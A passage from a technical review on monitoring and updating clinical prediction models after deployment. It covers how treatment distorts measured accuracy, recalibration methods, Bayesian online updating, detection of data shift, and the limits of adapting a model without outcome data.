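Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 50%. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 60 of these deteriorations. Only 40 of the 200 patients now deteriorate, so the model's apparent precision is 20%, even though the model is as good as before.

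If 50 of the 800 unflagged patients also deteriorate, the other measures change as follows.

| Measure | Without the extra treatment | In the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 44% |
| Specificity | 88% | 82% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 94% | 94% |

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how large this effect can become. They took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients and altered the patients' records to simulate successful treatment. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they used a chosen probability to decide whether to mark the patient as treated. If they did, and the patient had deteriorated, they used a second probability to decide whether to remove the deterioration from the record. As both probabilities approached 1, the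 AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions had not changed. It fell this low because the simulated treatment prevented deterioration in flagged patients, so most of the deteriorations still on record were among patients with low scores.

A program that withdrew models when their AUC fell would remove this one because its warnings had led to effective treatment. Refitting the model on these records would be no safer, because the flagged patients now look as if they had never been in danger.

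### Estimating what would have happened without the model

Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented. Let E be this number as a share of all patients. Then:

corrected precision = observed precision + E / share of patients flagged

In the example, the model prevented 60 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, so E is 0.06. The corrected precision is 0.20 + 0.06/0.20 = 0.50. Adding E to the overall rate of deterioration also corrects the sensitivity and specificity. The last row of the table needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts.

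Nobody can count the prevented deteriorations directly, so the hospital estimates them. For the periods before and after the model's introduction, it multiplies the treatment's effect on treated patients by the share of patients who get it, then subtracts the earlier result from the later one. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 40 percentage points in both periods, and its use rises from 10% to 25% of patients, E is 0.40 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.06.

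The result is sensitive to the assumed treatment effect. If treatment actually reduced risk by 30 points, the same records would imply a precision of 42.5%, so a hospital that assumed 40 points would overstate precision by 7.5 points. A hospital that overestimates the effect of its treatments could mistake a failing model's false alarms for events that treatment prevented. The error is smaller when the model hardly changes the number of patients treated, as when intensive care is already full and alerts only affect who gets a bed.

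Estimating the treatment effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. Doctors often treat a patient because of something the record doesn't contain, such as how ill the patient looks. If those patients do worse, the treatment will seem less effective than it is, and no test on the records alone can rule this out.

In simulations of a million patients, the corrected figures were close to the true ones. Without the correction, when treatment rates rose by 16 percentage points, sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and precision by about 65%. But none of the four scenarios included doctors acting on information that only they could see, which is the problem most likely to make the method fail in a hospital. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, which excludes models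 such as the Epic Deterioration Index that update their scores every 15 minutes.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines when a monitor can detect a real decline in performance despite treatment. In the simulations, a model predicts readmission and doctors can book an early follow-up visit for high-risk patients. A monitor that ignored these visits detected the decline fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because precision had already fallen when doctors began using the model, but it was among the slowest in some other cases.

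Their weighted alternatives estimate untreated risk from flagged patients who don't get a visit. If only 10% of patients of a given type go without a visit, each of them counts as ten patients. The more doctors trust the model, the fewer such patients there are, and if doctors treat everyone it flags, the method has no data to work with. Another monitor avoided these weights by checking whether predicted risks were too extreme in any of several patient groups, given the treatment each patient received. It was consistently the most powerful of the monitors that accounted for treatment, but it still assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

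Choosing at random who gets the follow-up visit removes the need for that assumption. In the simulations, this sped up detection of some changes and slowed detection of others. A hospital could instead hide the model's output for a random group of patients, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once the model is part of standard care.

### Good discrimination can hide harm

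Treatment can also make a harmful model look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

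Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with each type of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 30 with fast-growing ones do. The AUC rises to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A monitor of discrimination would record an improvement even though 20 more patients had died.

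Whether a change in AUC is good or bad depends on which patients doctors treated before and which they treat now. This result comes from an analysis of a simple case with two kinds of patient, in which doctors used to treat either everyone or no one.

| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
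| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The first row is closest to an ordinary hospital alert, and there a falling AUC indicates benefit. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that nothing else affects their outcomes. In practice, a new scanner or a different mix of patients can also lower the AUC, so software can't determine benefit or harm from the AUC alone.

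A calibration check would reveal a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survive. But if software automatically lowered the prediction to 30%, the warning would disappear while the hospital continued to withhold the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed anyone's chance of the outcome. Either patients got the same treatment as before, or the change in treatment had no effect. Continued good calibration may therefore mean that a model meant to improve treatment isn't working.

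One recommended approach is to measure patients' outcomes directly in a cluster-randomised trial, in which randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers have access to the model and others don't. If patients do better where the model is available, the model helps, whatever its AUC. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction gives weaker evidence because other treatments may have changed at the same time. The best time for such a trial is before doctors come to depend on the model.

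## Automatic recalibration from observed outcomes

When a hospital has reliable outcome data, software can use it to correct the model's probabilities. The smallest correction adds the same constant to every patient's log odds, and the largest replaces the model. More flexible corrections can fix more kinds of error, but they need data from more patients and do more damage when the data are misleading.

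### From one constant to a new model

In this table, logit(p) stands for the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Correction | New prediction | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept only | logit(p_new) = a + logit(p_old) | Everyone's odds, by the same factor |
| Intercept and slope (*Platt scaling*) | logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old) | Also how widely the risks are spread |
| *Isotonic regression* | p_new = g(p_old), where g never decreases | Errors of any shape, as long as higher scores still mean higher risk |
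| Added predictors | logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old) + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … | Also the order of patients |
| Full refit | A new model | Everything |

Software estimates the intercept, a, by fitting a logistic regression to data from recent local patients with the weight on the old log odds fixed at 1, as *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* describes. The intercept is then the only number to estimate.

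A hospital that knows only how common the outcome has become can use a shortcut to adjust each patient's predicted log odds, subtracting the log odds of the old frequency and adding those of the new one. Suppose the frequency falls from 20% to 10%. Its log odds go from −1.386 to −2.197, a change of −0.811. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log odds of −0.847. Adding −0.811 gives −1.658, which is a risk of 16%. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* used this shortcut to adjust a model from a group in which 45.6% of men had significant cancer to one in which 24.5% did, which cut every man's predicted odds by 61%.

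The shortcut is exact only for pure label shift. If the patients look the same as before and everyone's odds have fallen by the same factor, the constant a has to be slightly further from zero. In a clinic where half the patients used to have a 5% risk and half a 35% risk, a would be about −0.90, and the 30% prediction would become 15%.

Correcting only the intercept can't fix predictions that are too extreme. *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* tested a pneumonia model on Dutch trauma patients. The average prediction was 6.4%, but 10.6% of patients developed pneumonia. Correcting the intercept left the calibration slope at 0.609, so the predictions were still too extreme. Platt scaling would also multiply the log odds by about 0.6. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/T, where T is the temperature. For the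 malnutrition model at Mount Sinai, Liou and colleagues found that correcting both the intercept and the slope generally worked better than correcting the intercept alone.

Several sites can share part of a correction. *ACCEPT 3.0*, which predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), has a separate intercept for each country and one slope for all.

Isotonic regression sorts patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups whose outcome rates are in the wrong order. Suppose four equal groups with predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% had outcome rates of 4%, 12%, 9% and 30%. The software merges the middle two and gives both a risk of 10.5%. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of loan data, argues that isotonic regression is often preferable to Platt scaling because it is more flexible. However,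 it gives some patients with different original predictions the same risk, and it can fit chance differences between small groups as if they were real.

Recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so fixing a poor ranking requires a larger change to the model. A negative b would reverse the order, so software should reject that update. *Learning from drops* advises re-estimating the effects of individual predictors when their relationship with the outcome has changed, which can reorder patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* describes a way to measure this disruption. It considers all pairs of patients with different outcomes that the old model ranked correctly, and calculates the share that the new model also ranks correctly.

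### How many patients a correction needs

If a share r of patients have the outcome, estimating the intercept to within ±w at 95% confidence takes roughly 3.84/(w² × r(1 − r)) patients. Estimating the slope to the same precision takes that number divided by s², where s is the standard deviation of the patients' log odds. If 10% of patients have the outcome and s is 0.5, a typical value for a model that separates patients poorly, estimating to within ±0.1 takes about 4,300 patients for the intercept and 17,000 for the slope.

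Few hospitals outside large cities have so many. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission model in use at one urban and two mostly rural hospitals in Tennessee. They fitted Platt scaling to each year's patients and tested it on the next year's, from 2021 to 2024. The last column below shows the number that published guidelines require, divided by each hospital's volume in 2024.

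| Hospital | Patients required | Average available | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban | 14,244 | 42,303 | 4 months |
| Larger rural | 16,461 | 3,187 | 3.5 years |
| Smaller rural | 15,299 | 905 | 9.7 years |

Ten years of data would include many of the changes that recalibration is meant to correct. The correction fitted to the urban hospital's patients worked poorly at the two rural hospitals. Pooling all three hospitals' records hardly helped, because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them. Corrections fitted to each rural hospital's patients came closer to the ideal on average but varied more from year to year.

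The team also tried duplicating local records at random until each hospital had enough. They report that this worked at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one. Duplication adds no information, though, so a logistic regression on the duplicated records should give nearly the same answer as one on the originals, as it did in their second experiment.

That experiment used intensive-care records from across the United States. Brown and colleagues grouped hospitals by size and measured how far each correction left the intercept and slope from their ideal values of 0 and 1. In the Northeast, three groups of smaller hospitals had 1,158 to 1,842 cases each, less than half the recommended number. Their own corrections still came much closer to the ideal (distances of 0.20 to 0.50) than the main hospitals' correction did (0.90 to 1.07). In the South, a group with 3,242 of the recommended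 5,787 cases had a distance of 0.77 with its own correction and 0.20 with the main hospitals'. Artificial patient records from a neural network reduced the 0.77 to 0.39 at best, while pooling everyone's real records reduced it to 0.16. A shortage of cases therefore doesn't determine which correction to use, so a hospital has to compare them on later patients.

A full refit is riskier still. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, refitting the score on 250 new respondents lowered the median AUC by about 0.04 in every survey, because a typical sample contained only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. Newer data did not reliably help even when there was plenty of it. A score rebuilt on the immediately preceding survey was closely calibrated in only one of three later surveys.

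*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) tests a recalibration rule that could run unattended. If a statistical test finds the original predictions miscalibrated, software fits an intercept and slope to data from 500 local patients. If a second test still finds miscalibration, the software flags the recalibration as insufficient. It makes sense to automate the simple correction and involve a person if it fails. But passing the tests would be weak evidence of good calibration. With 500 patients and a 10% outcome rate, chance alone can shift the estimated intercept by about 0.29, so the tests could easily miss a 30% error in every patient's predicted odds.

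### Updating after every outcome

Waiting for thousands of cases before each correction is slow, and refitting from scratch on a handful gives erratic results. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise called *Bayesian logistic revision* (BLR). The method starts from a prior centred on the model as released and uses Bayes' rule to adjust the correction slightly after each outcome.

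The simplest case has only an intercept a to learn, with a prior that follows a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation σ. Suppose n patients all had a displayed risk of 20%, and k of them had the outcome. The most probable value of a is the one that satisfies

k − n × p(a) = a/σ²

where p(a) is the corrected risk. The left side is the number of outcomes beyond what the corrected model predicts, and the right side pulls a back towards zero. Let σ be 0.5, and suppose the true risk has fallen to 10%. After 100 patients with 10 outcomes, the corrected risk is 12.3%. After 1,000 patients with 100 outcomes, it is 10.3%.

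BLR assumes that the same correction is right for the whole period, so it adapts more slowly as evidence accumulates. If the displayed risk of 20% had been accurate for 10,000 patients before the true risk halved, the next 100 patients would lower the displayed risk only to 19.9%.

The Markov variant, MarBLR, addresses this by assuming that the right correction changes with probability α at each step. For the case where it has changed, MarBLR multiplies the variance of its current estimate by 1 + δ², which gives new outcomes more influence. It then weights the changed and unchanged cases by how well each fits the next outcome. If α or δ² is zero, MarBLR is the same as BLR.

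### Limits on harm and on slowness

Feng and colleagues judge an updating method by its *loss*, which for each patient is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient with a 20% prediction adds 1.61 if the outcome occurs and 0.22 if it doesn't. They then define two kinds of *regret*:

- **Type I regret** is how much higher the average loss is with updating than with the locked model, or zero if updating does better. It measures harm from updating.
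- **Type II regret** is how much higher the average loss is than with the best series of corrections that anyone could have chosen in hindsight, for a given set of change dates. It measures failure to adapt.

A locked model has no Type I regret, but its Type II regret can be large. Any method that adapts must accept some risk of Type I regret to reduce Type II regret.

For the intercept-only example, the theorem limits the total extra loss from BLR over T patients to ½ ln(1 + σ²T). With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 patients, that is 2.8, or 0.0028 per patient. Accurate predictions of 20% have an average loss of 0.50, so updating can worsen the average by at most 0.6%. The limit holds for any patients and any model, however bad. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters being learned, so the guarantee is weak for corrections with hundreds of inputs.

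MarBLR's limit has a second term that doesn't shrink as patients accumulate. If δ² is 1 and α is set for one change every 250 patients, the limit in the same example is about 0.012 per patient after 1,000 patients and 0.015 after 10,000. But MarBLR has a better limit on Type II regret when the right correction changes over time.

With these limits, a hospital can approve a specific rule. A person sets the largest acceptable Type I regret, and software derives how close the correction must stay to the original model. Feng and colleagues set the regret limit at 5% of the original model's loss in most of their experiments, and at 10% when the correction had ten extra inputs. Their proofs cover the exact Bayesian calculation, but their software uses an approximation.

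### Simulations and a test on COPD

In the simulations, each method updated a model over 500 patients, and the team repeated each condition 50 times. Recalibrating with separate terms for two patient groups lowered the calibration index, on which 0 is perfect, from 0.91 to 0.27 with BLR and 0.24 with MarBLR. When the correction could also use ten patient variables and the population had changed once at the start, the average AUC rose from 0.767 to about 0.80. When repeated changes made the model less accurate over time, updating slowed the decline without stopping it. The locked model's AUC started at 0.85 and averaged 0.803, while both updating methods averaged 0.819.

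The most interesting simulation combined the original model with another that software kept refitting:

logit(p) = θ₀ + θ₁ × (original score) + θ₂ × (refitted score)

The refitted model starts with a weight of zero and gains weight only if it predicts well. In one version, the team deliberately weakened it after 100 patients by refitting it on only the latest 30. Every combined model got worse at once, then recovered as the weights changed. The combination still had an average AUC of 0.658, compared with 0.624 for the locked model. A plain logistic regression, refitted on all earlier outcomes, did equally well at 0.659, so BLR mainly adds the limit on harm here.

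Feng and colleagues then replayed 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system between 2012 and 2020, of which 2,756 led to a COPD diagnosis. They trained a model on the first 2,500 admissions and fitted an initial correction on the next 1,000. The figures below are averages over four periods.

| Method | AUC | Calibration index | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked model | 0.904 | 1.53 | 0.099 |
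| Recalibration, BLR | 0.906 | 0.69 | 0.082 |
| Recalibration, MarBLR | 0.907 | 0.45 | 0.079 |
| Original and refitted models combined, BLR | 0.924 | 0.43 | 0.071 |
| Original and refitted models combined, MarBLR | 0.925 | 0.48 | 0.072 |
| Refitted model alone | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.078 |

Recalibration corrected much of the miscalibration but barely changed the AUC, as expected. The AUC rose to 0.924 and 0.925 because of the refitted model, which reached 0.924 by itself. Combining the refitted model with the original one improved calibration and put a limit on harm, which refitting alone did not.

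The gain in AUC probably came more from having more training data than from adapting to change. The locked model was trained on only 92 COPD cases, while the refitted one was eventually trained on thousands. A hospital whose original model was trained on a large dataset should expect a smaller gain.

### Patients whom an average doesn't protect

An update can satisfy a limit on average loss and still harm some patients, because gains for others offset the harm. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk. For 900 of them the true risk has fallen to 10%, and for the other 100 it is still 20%. A single intercept correction lowers everyone's predicted risk to about 11%. The average loss falls by 0.029, so Type I regret is zero. But the predictions for the 100 patients, which were correct before the update, are now about half the true risk, and a hospital that treats patients at a risk of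 15% or more would withhold treatment they need.

In Feng and colleagues' simulation, a single MarBLR correction improved calibration for both groups, but the smaller group, a fifth of the patients, still had a calibration index of 0.59, compared with 0.18 for the larger (lower is better). Adding terms for group membership changed these to 0.50 and 0.23, which narrowed the gap but made calibration slightly worse for the larger group. To guarantee average performance in each group, a hospital would have to run a separate copy of the method on each. Each copy would then learn from fewer patients, which would be a problem for the rural hospitals in Tennessee because they already have few.

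Good periods can likewise offset bad ones. Suppose the risk falls from 20% to 10% for 1,000 patients, and correcting the model reduces loss by up to 0.037 per patient. If the risk then returns to 20%, each prediction of 10% incurs 0.044 more loss than the locked model's 20%. The updated model could stay wrong for almost 900 patients before its total loss exceeded the limit. BLR would start to recover sooner, but its guarantee doesn't require this. The guarantee covers the whole stream of patients rather than any particular month, as it does in adaptive conformal inference.

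Delay weakens the guarantee further, because the proof assumes that each outcome, or each batch of outcomes, is known before the next prediction. The hospital in the earlier example makes 50 predictions a day about death within 30 days, so the first 1,500 patients after a sudden change get a correction based only on patients seen before the change. A bad update also stays in use for 30 days before the first evidence against it arrives. Feng and colleagues suggest waiting even longer before updating for some diagnoses, so that doctors have time to record cases they first missed. Their method also needs outcomes that the model's alerts haven't affected.

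Newer theory addresses groups and delayed outcomes together. *Multicalibration* means that predictions are calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) shows how to achieve it over time, even when outcomes arrive late, by using learning algorithms that already tolerate delay. The guarantee covers groups listed in advance, but it still applies only over the long run.

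### Retraining when the data change

Software can wait for an alarm before updating a model, instead of updating it constantly. Sharon Davis's group tested this on a model of kidney injury after heart catheterisation, with a procedure that chooses when and how much to update. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, the procedure retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice in six years, keeping it better calibrated than the original, which overestimated risk.

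That procedure monitors performance, so it has to wait for outcomes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses an alarm that doesn't need outcomes. It covers 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. A neural network predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team trained it on records from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use day by day from March 2019 to August 2020.

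Each day, software used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the model's outputs from the latest 14 days with earlier ones. When the test detected a shift, the software trained the network further on recent patients. The best settings were a p-value threshold of 0.01, samples of 1,000 encounters, 120 days between updates and 60 days of data for each update. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Training for longer at each update made the network overfit to the new patients and lose what it had learned from the old ones.

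Subasri and colleagues report that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 over the locked version (P = .007). That figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the locked model's AUC would have had to be 0.56 or lower, but the same study reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for its main diagnostic groups. It is plausible that updating improved the AUC, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

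Even if the figure were correct, it would probably be optimistic, because the team seem to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months they report. They measured how well the network ranked patients and how many it flagged correctly, but not its calibration. Their training gave extra weight to deaths, which tends to inflate predicted risks, so the updated network could have ranked patients better and still displayed the wrong probabilities.

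An update can also improve a model at one hospital while making it worse at another. As the team trained the network on more data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at academic ones. A vendor that retrains one shared model on all its customers' data could likewise improve it for some and worsen it for others without any of them noticing.

### When the right correction depends on the cause

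In the COPD study, recalibration gradually lowered the predicted risks because doctors were diagnosing COPD less often. If fewer patients had the disease, this correction was right. If doctors had only become less likely to record it, the recalibrated model would understate how many patients were ill. The predictions and recorded outcomes would look the same in both cases.

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model before asking why it is wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence, built at Hospital A, that is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. In one scenario, Hospital B recalibrates the model just before adopting Hospital A's grading.

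In a hypothetical example, Hospital B has 1,000 patients like those at Hospital A, but its pathologists call 400 tumours high-grade where Hospital A's would call 200. The 400 include many milder tumours, so a smaller share of them recurs. An adjusted intercept and slope can fit Hospital B's results perfectly, but only while its grading stays the same.

| Grading at Hospital B | Grade | Patients | True recurrence | Original model | Recalibrated model |
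| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own | High | 400 | 28% | 40% | 28% |
| Its own | Low | 600 | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Hospital A's | High | 200 | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| Hospital A's | Low | 800 | 10% | 10% | 8% |

If doctors offer extra treatment only when the predicted risk is at least 30%, those using the recalibrated model will not offer it to any of the 200 patients with high-grade tumours after the switch, 80 of whom will have a recurrence without it. With the original model, they would have offered it to all 200. Continued recalibration would eventually correct the error, but recurrences can take years to appear.

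In the other scenarios, such as the one where Hospital B's grading is unusual, the recalibrated model is mostly a problem when somebody uses it elsewhere. So the objection applies more strongly to publishing a corrected model than to correcting a model for the hospital that supplied the data. Swaminathan and colleagues also give no estimate of how often recalibration backfires, and they accept that hospitals may lack the data or expertise to find the cause of the miscalibration. While a hospital investigates, its patients keep getting predictions known to be wrong. If the error is large, a temporary intercept correction, with an end date and the original model kept ready, seems better than leaving the error in place.

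The real examples still show why one automatic remedy isn't enough. An atrial fibrillation model built on people in the community underestimated risk in hospital patients because those patients were at higher risk to begin with. Adjusting the intercept can largely fix this. A prostate cancer model had the wrong weight for family history because the research trial behind it had recorded every relative's cancer, while ordinary clinics tended to note only the serious ones. That input needs a new weight. Two dementia models stayed miscalibrated even after researchers refitted the intercept, because cholesterol and body-mass index relate to dementia differently at different ages.

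To avoid the harm at Hospital B, a monitor would need information that grading caused the miscalibration and that the hospital planned to change its grading on a specific date. The predictions and outcomes do not contain this information, so staff would have to enter it, for example in a log of changes to laboratory methods, equipment and diagnostic rules. They would also have to link each correction to the conditions it assumes. The software could then drop the correction on the day the grading changed and stop learning from patients graded the old way.

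Without such a log, software could still detect the drop in the share of high-grade tumours from 40% to 20% within a few hundred patients, long before their cancers recurred. It could then suspend further updates and alert a person to investigate. It couldn't safely restore the original model automatically, because the same drop would occur if Hospital B kept its own grading but began to see patients with milder disease. In that case, the recalibrated model would still be better.

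## Automatic adaptation without outcomes

Waiting for outcomes can leave a faulty model in use for months or years. *Test-time adaptation* changes a model as soon as new patients' data arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. It can adjust the final probabilities, the scale of the scores or some of the network's internal numbers. Each adjustment is right only if the data changed in a particular way, and a hospital often can't tell from the inputs whether that happened.

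### Correcting for a new disease frequency

Under pure label shift, multiplying every patient's predicted odds by the same factor corrects every prediction. When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier sepsis example, that factor is 2.25. A predicted risk of 30% (odds of 0.429) then becomes 49% (odds of 0.964). *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that the same correction applies to models deliberately trained on an unusually high share of sick patients.

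The hard part is finding the new prevalence. In some tools, the hospital supplies it. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a web application that predicts antibiotic resistance before culture results arrive and lets users enter their hospital's own resistance rate. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that adjusting classifiers to an estimated local prevalence in 30 medical tasks led to better decisions than current practice.

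Software can also estimate prevalence from the model's outputs, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) identifies two main ways to do it. The first uses the share of patients the model flags and its known error rates. If the model from the earlier example, which flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, now flags 24% of all patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. The second, *expectation–maximization* (EM), adjusts each patient's probability from the old prevalence to the current estimate, averages the results to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. EM needs well-calibrated probabilities, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first calibrates the model on held-out training data.

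Now suppose prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner doubles every patient's displayed odds. The model could then flag about 88% of sick patients and 17% of healthy ones, again 24% of all patients.

| | Disease became more common | Scanner doubled the displayed odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Share of patients flagged | 24% | 24% |
| Estimated prevalence | 20% | 20% |
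| True risk of a patient displayed at 30% | 49% | 18% |
| Displayed risk after the correction | 49% | 49% |

The scanner's effect called for halving the odds, but the correction more than doubled them.

In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in breast cancer slides from two scanners, then tested them on slides from a third. With one scanner held out, 35% of the candidate cells were dividing, but the network classified only 21% as dividing, and three prevalence estimators gave 4% to 9%. With another scanner held out, 38% were dividing, the network classified 58% as dividing, and the estimates were 61% to 67%. In both cases, correcting the predictions with these estimates pushed them further in the wrong direction.

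### Aligning scores from a new scanner

If the patients are the same and only the scanner has changed, software can map the new scores back onto the old scale. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) do this by matching percentiles, which keeps the images in the same order. If 90% of the old scanner's images scored below 0.5 and 90% of the new scanner's score below 0.7, a score of 0.7 from the new scanner becomes 0.5.

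A breast cancer model was trained, and its threshold set, on images from Hologic scanners, then applied to images from three other makes. On IMS Giotto scanners, alignment raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. The index barely changed on Siemens scanners (0.599 to 0.594) and GE scanners (0.644 to 0.640), though alignment restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for alignment, and a busy screening centre can collect that many in days.

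Alignment also copies the old scanner's calibration, including any miscalibration. In one example, the expected calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original scanner. But an average error of 0.13 is large in a programme where about 2% of images show cancer.

The method assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. If the disease has become more common, alignment removes the additional high scores as if they were a fault. Gao and colleagues tested this by removing cells at random to change the share that were dividing, which was originally between 35% and 43%. The table gives the F1 score of one small network, averaged over the three scanners.

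| Correction | Original share | 20% dividing | 60% dividing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| Score alignment | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
| Prevalence estimated by EM | 0.552 | 0.411 | 0.705 |
| Agreement with a larger network | 0.762 | 0.646 | 0.832 |
| Threshold chosen with correct labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

Alignment helped when the share of dividing cells was close to that in the training data, and otherwise made results worse. The team's own method (fourth row) adds one constant to the small network's log odds so that its predictions agree as closely as possible with those of a larger, slower network on the same unlabelled images. Five images were nearly enough. The method works only if the larger network performs well on images from the new scanner. When the larger network's threshold was poorly chosen, the small network barely improved (0.716 to 0.720).

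*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a more direct check, scanning the same slides on both machines. Because the tissue is identical, any difference must come from the scanning, and a change in prevalence can't distort the comparison. Corrections learned from these pairs brought the two machines' image features 16% to 39% closer together. However, staff must rescan the slides, and the study measured features, not diagnoses.

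Roschewitz and colleagues warn against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can investigate. A hospital could reasonably approve alignment in advance for a scanner change that staff have logged, if the mix of patients looks stable. Without such a record, software has no good basis for choosing between alignment and a prevalence correction, and the two can move the same scores in opposite directions.

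### A proof that inputs are not enough

For some changes, no method can find the right correction from inputs alone. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, use the same model and see patients with identical records. The model predicts a 20% risk of death for each patient. At North, a better treatment has cut the true risk to 10%. At South, a drug-resistant infection has raised it to 30%.

A method without outcomes can use only the model, the old data and the new inputs. These are the same at both hospitals, so the method must produce the same new prediction, q, at both. Its errors are |q − 10%| at North and |q − 30%| at South. They add up to at least 20 percentage points whatever q is, so the prediction is wrong by at least 10 points at one or both hospitals. Leaving the prediction at 20% makes the error exactly 10 points at each, and any other value makes the error larger than 10 points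 at one of them.

Choosing q at random doesn't help, because the method would draw it from the same distribution at both hospitals, and its average errors would still add up to at least 20 points. Inputs from a million more patients wouldn't help either, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same input distribution. If both hospitals treat patients with a risk of 15% or more, North should treat nobody and South should treat everybody, and no adaptation method without outcomes can get both right.

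*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new data that lack outcomes without assuming something about the kind of shift, and that no single method works for every kind. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example for learning a new classifier. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the limit to prediction sets. Without outcomes or an assumption about how risk depends on the inputs, a method can't both guarantee coverage for every diagnosis and keep the sets small.

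The scanner problem is easier because a new scanner usually changes how images look, and image files often record which machine took them. Guan and colleagues describe a detector that combines model outputs with image features to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. It could help software choose a correction after a scanner change, but it would detect no difference between North and South.

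### Changing the network itself

Score alignment can't improve a poor ranking, so other methods adjust the network. Many image networks contain *normalization layers*, which rescale each internal feature x:

x′ = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, usually fixed from the training data, while γ and β are a learned scale and shift. Suppose a feature had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a new scanner adds 3 to it. An average image now gets (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 instead of 0. Re-estimating μ from the new images gives 8, which brings the average image back to 0.

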